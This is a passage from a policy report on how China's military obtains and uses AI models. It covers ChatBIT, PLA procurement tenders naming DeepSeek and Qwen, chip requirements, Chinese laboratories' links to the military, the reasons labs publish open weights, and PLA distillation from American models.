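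Meta could instead sue for breach of contract, but a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. A researcher who copied LLaMA from an unofficial site might never have accepted Meta's terms. Some American courts also refuse to enforce contracts that forbid copying material that copyright doesn't protect. Henderson and Lemley's conclusions remain untested, because they knew of no developer that had gone to court over its rules on responsible use when they wrote. In 2023, Meta sent takedown requests to sites hosting LLaMA, but gave up as copies spread and recipients contested the requests.

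A stronger copyright claim would have helped little against the PLA. Under LLaMA's licence, disputes go to courts in San Mateo County, California, and a Chinese military institute could ignore their orders. A breach ends the licence automatically, but the user still has the files. Meta would also have to discover the breach, and it cannot see what happens on an isolated network. Outsiders know about ChatBIT because its makers wrote about it in a journal.

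Cheung calls the restrictions "paper tigers" and wants stronger oversight of how people use open models. Henderson and Lemley want legislators rather than companies to decide which uses of AI to prohibit. A statute would avoid the copyright problem, but it would be no easier to enforce inside the PLA, so the main opportunity to prevent military use comes before a model's weights are published.

### What the team could have used instead

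Meta argued publicly that ChatBIT made no difference. Its statement, quoted more fully in *Meta's military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI* (Meyer, 2024) than by Reuters, called "a single, and outdated, version" of an American model irrelevant compared with more than $1 trillion of Chinese investment. It added that Chinese companies were publishing their own models at least as fast as American ones. Meta had a strong interest in this conclusion because it was defending its release policy and would open Llama to US defence agencies days later. Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Committee on Foreign Affairs, drew the opposite conclusion and called for export controls.

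The investment figure is weak evidence, because money does not give a research team a usable model. The point about Chinese releases is easier to check. The table gives scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of subjects, on which guessing would earn about 25 per cent. The scores come from LMSYS and Alibaba's *Qwen Technical Report* (2023) and *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024).

| Model | Origin | Billions of weights | Scores reported | MMLU score |
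|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B, ChatBIT's base | United States | 13 | June 2023 | 47.0 |
| ChatGLM-6B | China | 6 | June 2023 | 36.1 |
| XVERSE-13B | China | 13 | September 2023 | 55.1 |
| Baichuan2-13B | China | 13 | September 2023 | 59.2 |
| Qwen-14B | China | 14 | September 2023 | 66.3 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | China | 34 | July 2024 | 76.8 |
| Qwen2-57B-A14B | China | 57 | July 2024 | 75.4 |

Different teams ran the tests, so small differences mean little, but Qwen-14B's 19-point lead over LLaMA-13B is large. Qwen-14B was almost the same size as LLaMA-13B and was available about nine months before the ChatBIT paper appeared. *LLMEval* (2023), a study of language models, provides a more direct comparison. Ziya-LLaMA-13B, a Chinese adaptation of ChatBIT's base model, scored 69.5 and ranked tenth, while Baichuan-13B-Chat, a Chinese model of the same size, scored 77.5 and ranked fourth.

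By mid-2024, when the ChatBIT paper came out, LLaMA-13B no longer had a lead over the PLA's best alternative model, so its gain in the working formula is zero. In early 2023, however, LLaMA-13B was well ahead of ChatGLM-6B, and the PLA could have benefited from it for at most seven months, until Chinese developers caught up. If the ChatBIT team began work then, LLaMA may have been a sensible choice.

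This calculation leaves out what Chinese developers learned from LLaMA. Some fine-tuned it directly, and the Yi models use its architecture, so Chinese alternatives might have arrived later if Meta had published nothing. The result also does not apply to Meta's newer models. In July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1, which it described as a rival to the best closed models. Llama 3.1 could have given the PLA a real advantage over using Chinese open models, but ChatBIT is not evidence that anyone in the PLA used Llama 3.1.

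There is no public evidence that any PLA unit used ChatBIT, though the PLA could have fielded it secretly. Reuters found nothing in the paper about whether the model had entered service, and neither the Chinese defence ministry nor the researchers' institutions replied to its questions. Cheung reports that the researchers considered the model ready for deployment, but that is their own assessment.

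ChatBIT is now outdated. Kimi K3 has more than 200 times as many weights as ChatBIT's base model, LLaMA-13B, and the PLA has since turned mainly to Chinese models, particularly DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen.

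## DeepSeek and Qwen in PLA tenders

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and by February PLA units were naming the company's models in purchase requests. Requests researchers have found since then cover hacking exercises, command systems, translation and hospital records. They show how a published model can reach an army without its developer's help. Much less is known about how many of the resulting systems work.

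### How often the notices name DeepSeek

In *Artificial Eyes*, a study for Recorded Future, Haver (2025) counted more than 150 references to DeepSeek in the procurement documents of the PLA and China's defence industry by late May 2025. Some documents appear in the count more than once, so the number of purchases is lower. The earliest document dates from February, and most are from March to May. DeepSeek appeared much more often than Alibaba's Qwen or ChatGLM, an open model from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University.

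Two studies from October 2025 give smaller counts. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, written for the Jamestown Foundation, found dozens of separate documents over six months that explicitly asked for tools built on DeepSeek. Reuters, in an investigation carried by the Taipei Times, saw a dozen such tenders from PLA bodies in 2025 and only one that named Qwen, but could not verify all the tenders Jamestown had seen. *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* later credited Jamestown with examining hundreds of DeepSeek tenders, but Reuters' account suggests that Cheung reviewed several hundred tenders in all, only dozens of which named DeepSeek.

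These are small numbers. Cheung and Lau estimate that the PLA's procurement portal posts around 25,000 notices a day, or about 4.5 million in six months, so even a hundred DeepSeek documents would be about one in 45,000. The daily figure is hard to reconcile with Datenna's *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2025), a company study that draws on some 850,000 PLA procurement records since 2020. At 25,000 a day, the portal would publish that many in 34 days, so either Datenna has only a small part of the records or the daily figure counts something broader.

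The ratio is a poor measure of interest because the portal also carries tenders for ordinary goods. CSET's collection of AI requests from 2023 and 2024 is a better baseline. It averages about 2,250 requests every six months, so dozens of DeepSeek documents would be a few per cent of that.

### What the units wanted

CSET returned to the subject in April 2026 with *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. McFaul and Bresnick drew on thousands of PLA documents from three years and found requests for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, iFlytek and other Chinese companies, though they give examples but no count. They also promised a fuller study of the PLA's language model purchases, but it was not among the newest reports CSET listed in early October.

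The House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China added more recent notices in a joint report on 20 November 2026. The Indian news agency IANS describes each notice in its account of the report, *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026). The committees' Republican chairmen want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work, so they had a reason to choose striking examples.

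| Date of notice | What the military wanted | Models named | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model for an office network, adaptable for local use | Zhipu's GLM | IANS |
| March 2025 | A cyber range in Anhui province | DeepSeek and others | McFaul and Bresnick |
| May 2025 | Sixteen H100 chips for sensor research | DeepSeek-70B, Qwen-32B | McFaul and Bresnick |
| August 2025 | Translation, document drafting, flight-path and image analysis | DeepSeek | McFaul and Bresnick |
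| January 2026 | Servers for an "intelligent command information system" | DeepSeek, Qwen | IANS |
| May, probably 2026 | Software and agent development with no internet access | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax | IANS |
| 2 July, probably 2026 | Medical records and help with clinical decisions | DeepSeek or Qwen | IANS |
| 10 July, probably 2026 | A cyber range | DeepSeek | IANS |

IANS gives no year for the last three notices, but its report is from November 2026, so they are presumably from that year. McFaul and Bresnick also describe a request for a DeepSeek system to command a group of unmanned vehicles, and another for a DeepSeek model to support "psychological attack" and propaganda.

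The Pentagon's annual report on China, quoted by DefenseScoop (2025), lists three military uses for language models: coding for cyber operations, answering questions for decision-makers and tailoring content for influence campaigns. The tender notices include all three, but they also include a good deal of ordinary office work, and the medical system would look much the same in a civilian hospital. The number of tenders that name DeepSeek is therefore a poor guide to how many weapons use it.

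### One cyber range or two

A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which people practise attack and defence. CSET's *Downrange* explains that attackers who want to precisely damage a physical system, such as an electrical substation, often need to rehearse on a copy of it.

The Anhui notice of March 2025 required a range that could integrate with DeepSeek and other large models and offer "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". The notice of 10 July used the same two phrases. IANS does not name the unit behind the July notice, so the two notices could describe the same project or separate ones.

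The shared wording suggests that the two notices are related. If the second dates from July 2025, it is probably a later stage of the Anhui purchase, since one PLA purchase can produce several notices. If it dates from July 2026, it came sixteen months after the first and could be a repeat tender, an expansion or another unit's copy of the specification. The published details do not establish whether the notices belong to the same purchase, and counting them as one project avoids overstating the evidence.

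"Intelligent attack" could mean a program that plays the intruder while defenders practise, or a tool that hackers rehearse with before using it on a real target. In either case, the PLA was asking for a training facility. The House committees did not identify a live operation in which the PLA used DeepSeek.

### How a published model gets onto an isolated network

A PLA unit names the model it wants in a tender, and it can do so confidently because anyone can try the model beforehand. The bidders all have free access to the same weights, so, as *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* argues, they compete mainly on how quickly they can deliver a working system. The winner downloads the weights, copies them onto servers inside the military network and connects the model to the unit's documents. It may also fine-tune the model on the unit's data.

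An integrator does not have to tell the developer that it is selling a model to the PLA. DeepSeek published R1 under the MIT licence, which allows any use, so an integrator that sells R1 to the PLA does not break DeepSeek's terms, unlike ChatBIT's makers, who broke the terms of the model they built on.

An integrator can switch models easily, as the Chinese data and AI company TRS has done. According to Haver, TRS launched its Tuotian model in June 2023, rebuilt it on a DeepSeek model in April 2024 and had added R1 by March 2025, within two months of R1's release. TRS says that customers for its intelligence-analysis version include the PLA's National Defense University and its National University of Defense Technology (NUDT). Another supplier, DataExa, built a military model with a platform that combined ChatGLM, Meta's Llama and BLOOM, an open model from the BigScience research project.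 DataExa later used Qwen in a patent application for a fine-tuning method meant to reduce false statements.

An integrator keeps its software, customers and security clearances when it changes models, so integrating one model makes the next easier to integrate, and a better release can reach the same military users quickly. A product's name may not reveal which model it uses. The chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee warn that American companies can download a Chinese model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. The PLA's suppliers can do the same, so searches for "DeepSeek" probably miss some systems that use it.

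Most of this route would also work with a closed Chinese model. The developer could sell the PLA a private licence and install the weights on the isolated network, where the PLA's data would be just as safe from outsiders. For fine-tuning, it could hand over the weights or send its own engineers with the necessary clearance. PLA requests naming iFlytek's models suggest that some units would consider suppliers that sell their own AI.

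Open weights make the biggest difference at the stage where the integrator obtains the model. A private licence requires the developer's consent, and a developer with customers abroad might refuse. The PLA unit would also have to tell the developer something about its project. Beijing could overrule a Chinese developer that refused, but the PLA could get an American model's unpublished weights only through theft or a leak.

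The May notice shows another advantage of published weights. The PLA wanted models from four competing developers to work on an internal network with no internet connection. A single contractor could install published weights for all four without negotiating a private licence with each developer. However, the notice was a request for comments, which usually comes before a formal tender, so it shows what the PLA had in mind but not that it bought anything.

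Publishing Chinese models' weights has therefore mostly made access faster and wider. The PLA could probably have obtained DeepSeek's weights privately with enough effort, but dozens of units and small integrators would have found that much harder than downloading a file.

### Chips for running the models

An integrator still has to find suitable hardware. In May 2025, a PLA research laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which are subject to American export controls. McFaul and Bresnick report that the laboratory wanted the chips to model electromagnetic and infrared characteristics, which probably means how targets appear to radar and heat sensors. The work would use DeepSeek-70B and Qwen-32B.

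Three of the sixteen H100s would be enough to hold both models. At two bytes per weight, the models need about 204 gigabytes of memory, and each H100 has 80. Full fine-tuning typically takes about 16 bytes per weight, because the computer also stores corrections and running averages for every weight. For the larger model's 70 billion weights, that comes to 1,120 gigabytes, and sixteen H100s have 1,280. The laboratory may therefore have planned to train the larger model on its own data, although it could also have wanted the extra chips to serve many users or run other calculations.

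DeepSeek-70B is probably based on an American model, since the 70-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek released alongside R1 is Meta's Llama 3.3, fine-tuned on R1's answers. The PLA probably gained little from Meta's contribution, because DeepSeek also released a 32-billion-parameter version based on Qwen that performed about as well.

The full R1 model is much larger, with 671 billion weights. At one byte each, the weights alone would require the memory of nine H100s. A headquarters could accommodate that hardware, but it is far too much for a vehicle or a drone.

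PLA units have looked for American chips in other ways too. A July 2025 request was for a server with Nvidia's H20, a less powerful chip designed for the Chinese market. Another, from July 2024, was for 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer from a supplier that could provide Nvidia's V100 or A100 chips. McFaul and Bresnick write that hundreds of requests between 2023 and 2026 were for advanced American-designed AI hardware. They cannot tell how much of it the PLA uses, and many of the documents they reviewed require Chinese technology instead.

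The leading Chinese alternative comes from Huawei. Cheung and Lau report that one of the largest PLA contracts went to Shanxi 100 Trust, which sells computers built mainly around Huawei's Kunpeng processors and Ascend AI chips. Its defence contracts, worth tens of millions of yuan, are all for AI hardware. That makes sense when the model is free, because the buyer can spend its budget on machines and installation.

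Patent applications suggest that researchers still preferred Nvidia chips. The Taipei Times reported that, over two years, academics at NUDT and seven universities with defence ties referred to A100 chips in 35 applications and to Ascend hardware in 15. Some of the Nvidia chips may have reached China before the United States restricted their export in 2022. Nvidia says that using restricted chips for military work would be a "nonstarter" without its support and software, but the H100 request shows that at least one PLA laboratory was willing to try.

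McFaul and Bresnick conclude that tighter chip controls would slow the PLA, partly by slowing the Chinese companies that develop its models. This argument is reasonable for training new frontier models, which takes enormous amounts of hardware, but much weaker for models that are already public, since a PLA unit could run the 70-billion-parameter model on two H100s.

### PLA authors' doubts about DeepSeek

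A paper from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) reported that DeepSeek's design cuts energy use in training by roughly 40 per cent compared with models like GPT-4. Another Chinese study put DeepSeek at about one-eighth of GPT-4's size and suggested that it could run on drones. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size or energy use, so both comparisons depend on guesses. The full DeepSeek models would not fit on a drone, though smaller versions might.

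Other PLA authors are more sceptical. Cheung and Lau cite experts at the Army Artillery and Air Defense Academy who consider R1 too big for small unmanned vehicles and think DeepSeek's "more compact" V3 would suit them better. The experts are wrong about size, because both models have 671 billion weights. R1 is slower mainly because it writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. The experts' more serious complaint is that V3 reasons less deeply and sometimes gives unstable or risky tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively.

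Defence research institutes found that response times varied and that results were hard to reproduce when the network was under stress. They also thought some tests had used too few examples to support firm conclusions. Earlier PLA writing raised similar objections to language models in general. Haver cites an August 2024 article in PLA Daily, the armed forces' official newspaper, that compared the models to encyclopaedias. It argued that they can draw only on their training data and so cannot replace current intelligence. Researchers at the Academy of Military Science warned that the models' limits could have catastrophic consequences in command systems.

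Connecting a model to live reports would solve part of the first problem, but secrecy makes adapting the model difficult. The Academy's researchers wrote in 2023 that they lacked enough suitable text to train intelligence models, and that state secrets were difficult to use. Downloading a better model is quick, but it would not give the PLA a large collection of classified documents that it is willing to train on. Haver adds that a model trained to follow the Communist Party's line could reinforce Chinese intelligence services' tendency to assume the worst about foreigners.

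Some Chinese analysts also worry that openness itself is a weakness, because it could expose code, leak data or help an enemy manipulate the model. Supporters of wide deployment propose verification across several sites, watermarks to help trace leaks and stronger login checks. None of these measures would stop the United States from downloading the same weights. American analysts could test R1 in advance on their own computers until they found inputs that misled it, and some of these inputs might also work against a PLA system built on R1. Fine-tuning would make such an attack harder but would not rule it out.

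### From tender to service

Most of the evidence consists of purchase requests. McFaul and Bresnick write that their findings show the PLA "deploying" commercial models, but the documents they describe are purchase requests. They acknowledge that such documents do not support comprehensive claims about what the PLA has adopted.

There is some evidence that the PLA has awarded contracts for DeepSeek tools. Cheung and Lau found that private companies, not state-owned ones, had won most of them. TRS's customer list suggests that at least some PLA institutions have received a DeepSeek-based product, but the list comes from TRS, the seller. An award also does not prove that the supplier can do the work. In February 2026, the PLA banned 100 Trust over falsified bids, only months after Cheung and Lau had singled out the company.

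Companies began advertising military products soon after R1 appeared. Landship, a Chinese integrator, claimed in its promotional paper *DeepSeek 军用场景智能化应用白皮书* (February 2025) that DeepSeek could help plan operations and pick out military sites in satellite images. V3 and R1 process only text, so such a system would need a separate model to read the images.

Claims about tests are often just as hard to accept. The Taipei Times reported that researchers at Xi'an Technological University had used a DeepSeek system to assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a task they said would take human planners 48 hours. That would give the planners about 17 seconds per scenario, which is too little time for the kind of planning the comparison implies. Reuters could not verify the result.

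The most believable example of actual use is in research. A senior figure at the Shenyang Aircraft Design Institute, who helped develop the J-15 and J-35 fighter jets, said in 2025 that the team was using DeepSeek, which could offer new methods for aeronautical research. Cheung and Lau report that some pilot projects are also under way.

The P60, a military vehicle that NORINCO unveiled in February 2025, is the closest to a finished weapon system in these sources. NORINCO said it runs on DeepSeek and can carry out combat-support tasks on its own at 50 kilometres an hour. A language model is poorly suited to steering at that speed, so DeepSeek more likely handles instructions or planning. Reuters could not establish whether all the products it found in the documents had been built.

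No public source names a combat unit that relies on DeepSeek or Qwen in operations. Such use would probably be classified, so the absence of public examples is only weak evidence that no unit does.

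## Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba: do the laboratories themselves work with the military?

PLA units and their contractors can download a Chinese model without contacting the company that made it, so a tender that names DeepSeek or Qwen does not prove that DeepSeek or Alibaba works for the PLA. For most Chinese developers, there is little public evidence of direct dealings with the military. There is more for Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai), which makes the GLM models. The US government has restricted exports to Zhipu for aiding the PLA, and two committees of Congress suspect that a Chinese cyber-espionage unit has a channel to the company.

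A laboratory's ties to the military affect how much the PLA gains from an open release. If the laboratory would give the PLA its best model privately, the PLA gains little when the laboratory also publishes it.

### Why Washington put Zhipu on the Entity List

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department added Zhipu and its subsidiaries, ten companies in all, to the Entity List. American companies need a licence to send goods or technology to anyone on it, and BusinessWorld notes that the department generally refuses to grant one. Geopolitechs' *Zhipu AI* called Zhipu the first Chinese language-model company on the list, although iFlytek, which also makes language models, had been on it since 2019 over surveillance in Xinjiang.

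The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Makes Revisions to the Entity List to Strengthen U.S. National Security* (2025) says that the ten companies advanced China's military modernisation by developing and integrating advanced AI research. The Commerce Department's published explanation names no project, customer or contract. The bureau's rules require "specific and articulable facts", but these need only show a significant risk that a company will act against American security interests, so a company can be listed without ever having sold anything to an army.

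According to the Federal Register (2025), the committee of government departments that manages the list adds a company by majority vote but can remove one only by unanimous vote. One department's objection is enough to keep Zhipu on the list, so its continued presence does not mean that every department still agrees with the original decision.

Zhipu replied that the listing had no factual basis and would have little effect on its business (Yicai Global, *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big Business Impact*). The accusation and the denial are both too general for an outsider to check much of either. There is more evidence for Zhipu's prediction about its business. In February 2026 it released GLM-5, a model with 744 billion weights that can run on Huawei chips. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a study for the Center for a New American Security, reports that GLM-5 scored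 just behind leading American models on popular coding tests.

### State investors and private installations

Zhipu has several state investors. The Standard's *US blacklisted Zhipu AI gets fresh funding from Chinese state firm* reports that Huafa Group, a state-owned conglomerate in Zhuhai, invested 500 million yuan ($69 million) shortly after the US blacklisted the company. Zhipu raised about $558 million by selling shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, reported that 11 large investors, including Beijing's state-owned capital, had taken 70 per cent of the offering.

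These investments are weak evidence of military work, because Chinese cities compete to back promising AI companies for economic reasons. However, The Edge Singapore reports that support from investors, including local government funds, helped Zhipu win contracts with state-owned enterprises, which prefer their own customised systems to public cloud services.

Zhipu has a business segment that develops customised services on the customer's own infrastructure, according to Zawya's profile of the company under its legal name, *Knowledge Atlas Technology JSC Ltd*. A team that can install Zhipu's GLM model inside a state bank could do the same on an isolated military network, and Zhipu would not have to publish the model first.

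The PLA's October 2024 notice requesting GLM models for an office network could have led to a sale of this kind. At the time, Zhipu had published a small model, GLM-4-9B, but kept its larger GLM-4-Plus closed. Any integrator could have downloaded the small model for the PLA, but supplying the larger one would have needed Zhipu's help. IANS does not specify which GLM models the notice covered or whether anyone won the contract.

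### Visits from the Cyberspace Force

In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China alleged, in an annex to their joint report, that people associated with the 1st Bureau of the PLA Cyberspace Force had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August. The committees understood the bureau's work to include cyber espionage, electronic warfare and signals intelligence (intercepting communications).

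The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and Zhipu. American intelligence agencies use this phrase for a judgement that is plausible and credibly sourced but not corroborated well enough for higher confidence, and the committees presumably meant something similar. The public annex on Zhipu is less than a page long. The report also has a classified annex, so the committees may have seen evidence they could not publish.

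IANS notes that the report did not cover what the visitors discussed. They may have wanted a private copy of GLM, early access to an unreleased model or help with an operation, since Zhipu's recent models are unusually good at hacking. Or they may have come to assess whether those models threatened China's own networks, to warn the company about foreign spies or to recruit its engineers. The visits do not show that Zhipu sold the PLA anything, adapted a model for it or gave it unpublished weights. IANS includes no reply from Zhipu, and the company's 2025 denial concerned the Entity List.

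The visits are still better evidence of a direct tie than the tenders, because a unit that only wanted to run a published model would have little reason to keep visiting the developer's headquarters.

### DeepSeek and the 150 procurement records

In an April 2025 report quoted by CyberScoop, the House Select Committee concluded that DeepSeek's website and app were a direct channel for gathering intelligence on Americans. According to HSToday, the committee also found it highly likely that DeepSeek had copied American models through unlawful distillation, and cited reports that the company used tens of thousands of restricted Nvidia chips. These accusations concern how DeepSeek built its models and what it does with users' data, and are not evidence that it supplied the PLA.

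In June 2025, a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations and would probably continue to do so. As evidence, the official cited more than 150 mentions of DeepSeek in procurement records from the PLA and the defence industry. The official also said the company had provided technology services to PLA research institutions. Reuters could not independently verify the claims, and DeepSeek did not answer its questions.

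The number of mentions matches Haver's count for Recorded Future. This is evidence of demand for DeepSeek's models, but not that the company itself met that demand. American companies also use Chinese models without dealing directly with the developers. Airbnb told the House committees that it ran customised Qwen models on machines in the United States for customer support, and that it had neither paid a Chinese developer nor signed a commercial agreement with one. A PLA unit that runs DeepSeek's models may have had no more contact with the company than Airbnb had with Alibaba.

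Providing technology services to PLA institutions would be much stronger evidence of cooperation, because it would involve DeepSeek's staff. But the official did not identify the institutions or produce a contract. The public record is therefore much stronger evidence that the PLA wants DeepSeek's models than that DeepSeek willingly helps it.

### Alibaba and the Pentagon's list

The allegations against Alibaba are mostly about its cloud and data businesses. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported on a White House memo accusing the company of helping the PLA with operations against targets in the United States. According to the memo, Alibaba gave the Chinese authorities and the PLA access to customer data, including internet addresses and payment records, and supplied them with AI services. The memo also alleged that employees had passed on knowledge of unpatched software flaws.

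The memo drew on declassified intelligence, but the newspaper could not verify the allegations. Alibaba called them "complete nonsense" and an attempt to manipulate public opinion. If the memo is right, Alibaba already works with the PLA more closely than any tender naming Qwen suggests, and publishing Qwen's weights would be a minor part of its help to the military.

The Pentagon also keeps a list of "Chinese military companies" that operate in the United States. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, listed companies face closer scrutiny under export rules and in federally funded research. The law behind the list covers companies that the PLA owns or controls, but also "military-civil fusion contributors", which can include companies that took part in certain state research programmes or industrial zones. Being on this list, like being on the Entity List, therefore does not prove that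 a company has sold to the military.

The Pentagon told Congress in late 2025 that Alibaba belonged on the list. In February 2026 it posted a version that named the company, then withdrew it the same day. Alibaba replied that it was neither a military company nor part of any military-civil fusion strategy. It has a clear commercial interest in denying this because it has customers abroad.

### Why Chinese laboratories publish weights

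Most of the motives for open release are commercial. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, describes a cycle in which free models attract users, whose work improves the models and brings in more users. Outside developers had made more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models by March 2026.

Publication also eases the shortage of chips. A developer that keeps its model closed needs enough hardware to serve all its users. If it publishes the weights, users and foreign cloud companies can run the model on their own machines, including American chips that the developer could not buy. Luong cites estimates that four American technology companies invested at least $350 billion in 2025, much of it in data centres, compared with less than $40 billion for China's main cloud providers. Another estimate puts the Chinese figure as high as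 $98 billion.

Chinese developers give up less revenue by publishing their models than American companies would, because Chinese customers are less willing to pay for software. A free model can also win customers for paid services. The brokerage KGI (2026) describes Zhipu's strategy as balancing open release with installation on customers' premises, which suits customers who lack the engineers to run a model themselves.

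Openness helps with recruitment too. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told a Chinese business publication in 2024 that publishing was more cultural than commercial, and that it earned a company respect and made it attractive to work for. Openness also seems to appeal to investors. The Beijing Municipal Government's *'Global LLM First–Mover' Goes to Beijing* (2026) lists a growing presence in open-source projects among the advantages that draw international investors to Chinese developers, though the city is not a neutral judge of its own companies.

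Finally, the state encourages publication. The House committees cite an instruction from the State Council, China's cabinet, to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". Luong reports that Beijing subsidises access to models and that some provinces have offered to cut cloud companies' electricity bills by as much as half. Luong leaves open whether China prefers openness or has adapted to a lack of chips. The House committees report that the licences for some new models now require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, which suggests that some companies see openness as a way to build a market.

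### Is military demand among the motives?

Military sales give a laboratory little reason to publish a model's weights. Zhipu's revenue in 2024 was 312.4 million yuan, or about $43 million. In CSET's contract data, private suppliers received an average of about $170,000 per AI contract, which would have been 0.4 per cent of Zhipu's revenue. The developer earns no licence fee when an integrator downloads a free model and sells the finished system to the PLA. A laboratory that wanted revenue from the PLA would do better to keep its weights private and charge for each installation.

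The state's military and civilian motives are harder to separate, but military demand is at most a minor reason for it to encourage open release. China's 2017 AI plan promoted both military and civilian uses and, as Remler notes, called for technology to flow both ways between military and civilian research. Officials who encourage open release probably welcome the benefit to the PLA. But the targets that Luong describes in the State Council's "AI+" initiative of August 2025 concern science, industry, public services, governance and international cooperation. Publishing a model also makes it available to the armed forces of the United States and Taiwan, so it would be an odd way to arm the PLA.

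### What publication adds when private supply is likely

Remler argues that practical friction slows the PLA's adoption of civilian technology, but that no Chinese company has the legal basis or political room to refuse the Communist Party. Kania and Laskai were more doubtful that Beijing compels companies routinely. Their disagreement is partly about how likely a laboratory is to supply the PLA without publishing, and the working formula can include that as a probability *p*:

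gain ≈ (1 − *p*) × absorption × lead² ÷ *r*

In the earlier Claude Fable 5 example, with a five-point lead and absorption of 0.5, the PLA gains about 11 point-months from publication if the developer would never supply the model privately. If there is a 90 per cent chance of private supply, the gain falls to about 1 point-month. A Chinese laboratory with close state ties, such as Zhipu, is probably nearer the second case. An American laboratory that refuses to serve the PLA is in the first case, so publishing an equally strong model would give the PLA about ten times as much as in the second.

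This calculation optimistically assumes that private supply is as quick as a download. If negotiations, security checks and installation took two months, publication would save the PLA that time. With the same lead and absorption, the saving is worth 5 point-months, almost half of the full gain. Publication therefore probably gives the PLA some benefit even in Zhipu's case.

Open release adds much more for groups with no such connections. Foreign companies, criminals and armies without strong domestic laboratories could rarely get a private copy of a leading Chinese model. The House committees cite public reports that an attacker who breached several large South Korean financial institutions in September and October 2026 used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. That attacker needed published weights, or at least cheap access to the model, far more than the 1st Bureau would.

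### Moonshot and MiniMax

Moonshot AI and MiniMax have no known military contracts, but the PLA's May notice for an offline development project named both companies' models, alongside DeepSeek and Qwen. MiniMax has a reason to avoid visible military work, because it raised $619 million on the Hong Kong stock exchange, where foreign investors can buy its shares. Both companies are probably less likely than Zhipu to supply the military willingly, so the publication of their models matters more.

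The same notice suggests that any one company's decision has a limited effect. If MiniMax had kept its weights private, the PLA could still have built the project on the other three families, losing only whatever MiniMax did better. Moonshot has more influence when Kimi is clearly the best Chinese open model, but only until another Chinese laboratory releases an equally good one.

The PLA would lose more if every Chinese laboratory stopped publishing at once. It would then depend on laboratories to supply models privately, and Zhipu would be an obvious candidate because it has state investors and experience installing models on customers' premises.

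## PLA researchers and closed American models: training on their outputs

Chinese military researchers have also trained models on the outputs of American models that they cannot download. Anyone with an account can save a closed model's answers and train another model on them, a method called distillation. Since an army can already gain something from closed models this way, open release matters only for what it adds beyond distillation.

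### How one model learns from another's answers

In distillation, a strong "teacher" model answers a set of questions, and developers train a weaker "student" model on the answers. Suppose the teacher answers question *x* with the tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce this quantity:

loss = −Σₜ log *P*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁)

*P* is the probability the student assigns to the teacher's next token, so the loss falls as the student becomes more likely to generate the teacher's text.

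The final answer to a maths problem may be only two or three tokens long, while a worked solution can run to 500. A student model given the worked solution is trained to predict every step, and can then use similar steps on new problems. Final answers alone give it little to generalise from. Cheung's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* calls this reasoning the main prize, because it is very expensive to develop and is where American laboratories have their clearest lead.

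A project may need little data. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters story based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes work at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in 2024. Researchers there selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with another OpenAI model, producing 10,750 examples in two languages. They used these to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Qwen was already a capable open-weight model, so the examples only had to improve skills it largely had.

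Distillation is legal and common, and American companies use it to make smaller versions of their own models. The dispute with China is about training on the outputs of someone else's model without permission.

### What the military papers describe

*Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026), a Reuters story, reports on a review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents. Cheung analysed over 60 of the papers, according to a longer copy of the story, Aaj TV's *Chinese military used US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). Reuters verified the literature and found about two dozen more military-linked cases.

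In the clearest case, researchers at PLA Unit 96941 wanted software that summarises source code but considered outside models unsuitable for classified material. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise code, then trained a domestic model on the summaries that could run entirely inside military networks. Reuters describes the code that GPT-3.5 processed as sensitive, but given the researchers' concern about outside models, they more likely sent OpenAI harmless code and kept the classified code for the finished model.

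Cheung reports that the unit made several small models whose summaries were about as accurate, complete and concise as GPT-3.5's. Distillation works best on a single narrow task like this one, and the result does not show that the small models matched GPT-3.5 at anything else. Reuters calls Unit 96941 an intelligence and cyber-warfare unit, while Cheung thinks it may belong to the Rocket Force, which uses unit numbers beginning with 96.

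Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to write training examples for a program that classifies text. They suggested using the program for social media monitoring and content moderation. This is closer to buying labelled data than to copying Claude, because the program can sort posts but cannot write or reason.

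Cheung adds a third case, involving researchers at Xidian University and a counterterrorism laboratory of the People's Armed Police, China's paramilitary force. The researchers asked OpenAI's InstructGPT for eight answers to each question and corrected the weaker ones by hand. They said training their own model on the results had greatly improved it.

Other papers in the Reuters review do not involve American models. Researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology used distillation to shrink their own image-processing model so that it could run on a drone's small computer with no communications link. A team at the Academy of Military Science also used distillation to fit its own target-recognition model on a small computer, for simulated operations at sea. The figure of 80 is therefore not a count of cases in which the PLA learned from OpenAI or Anthropic, and neither Reuters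 nor Cheung gives that count.

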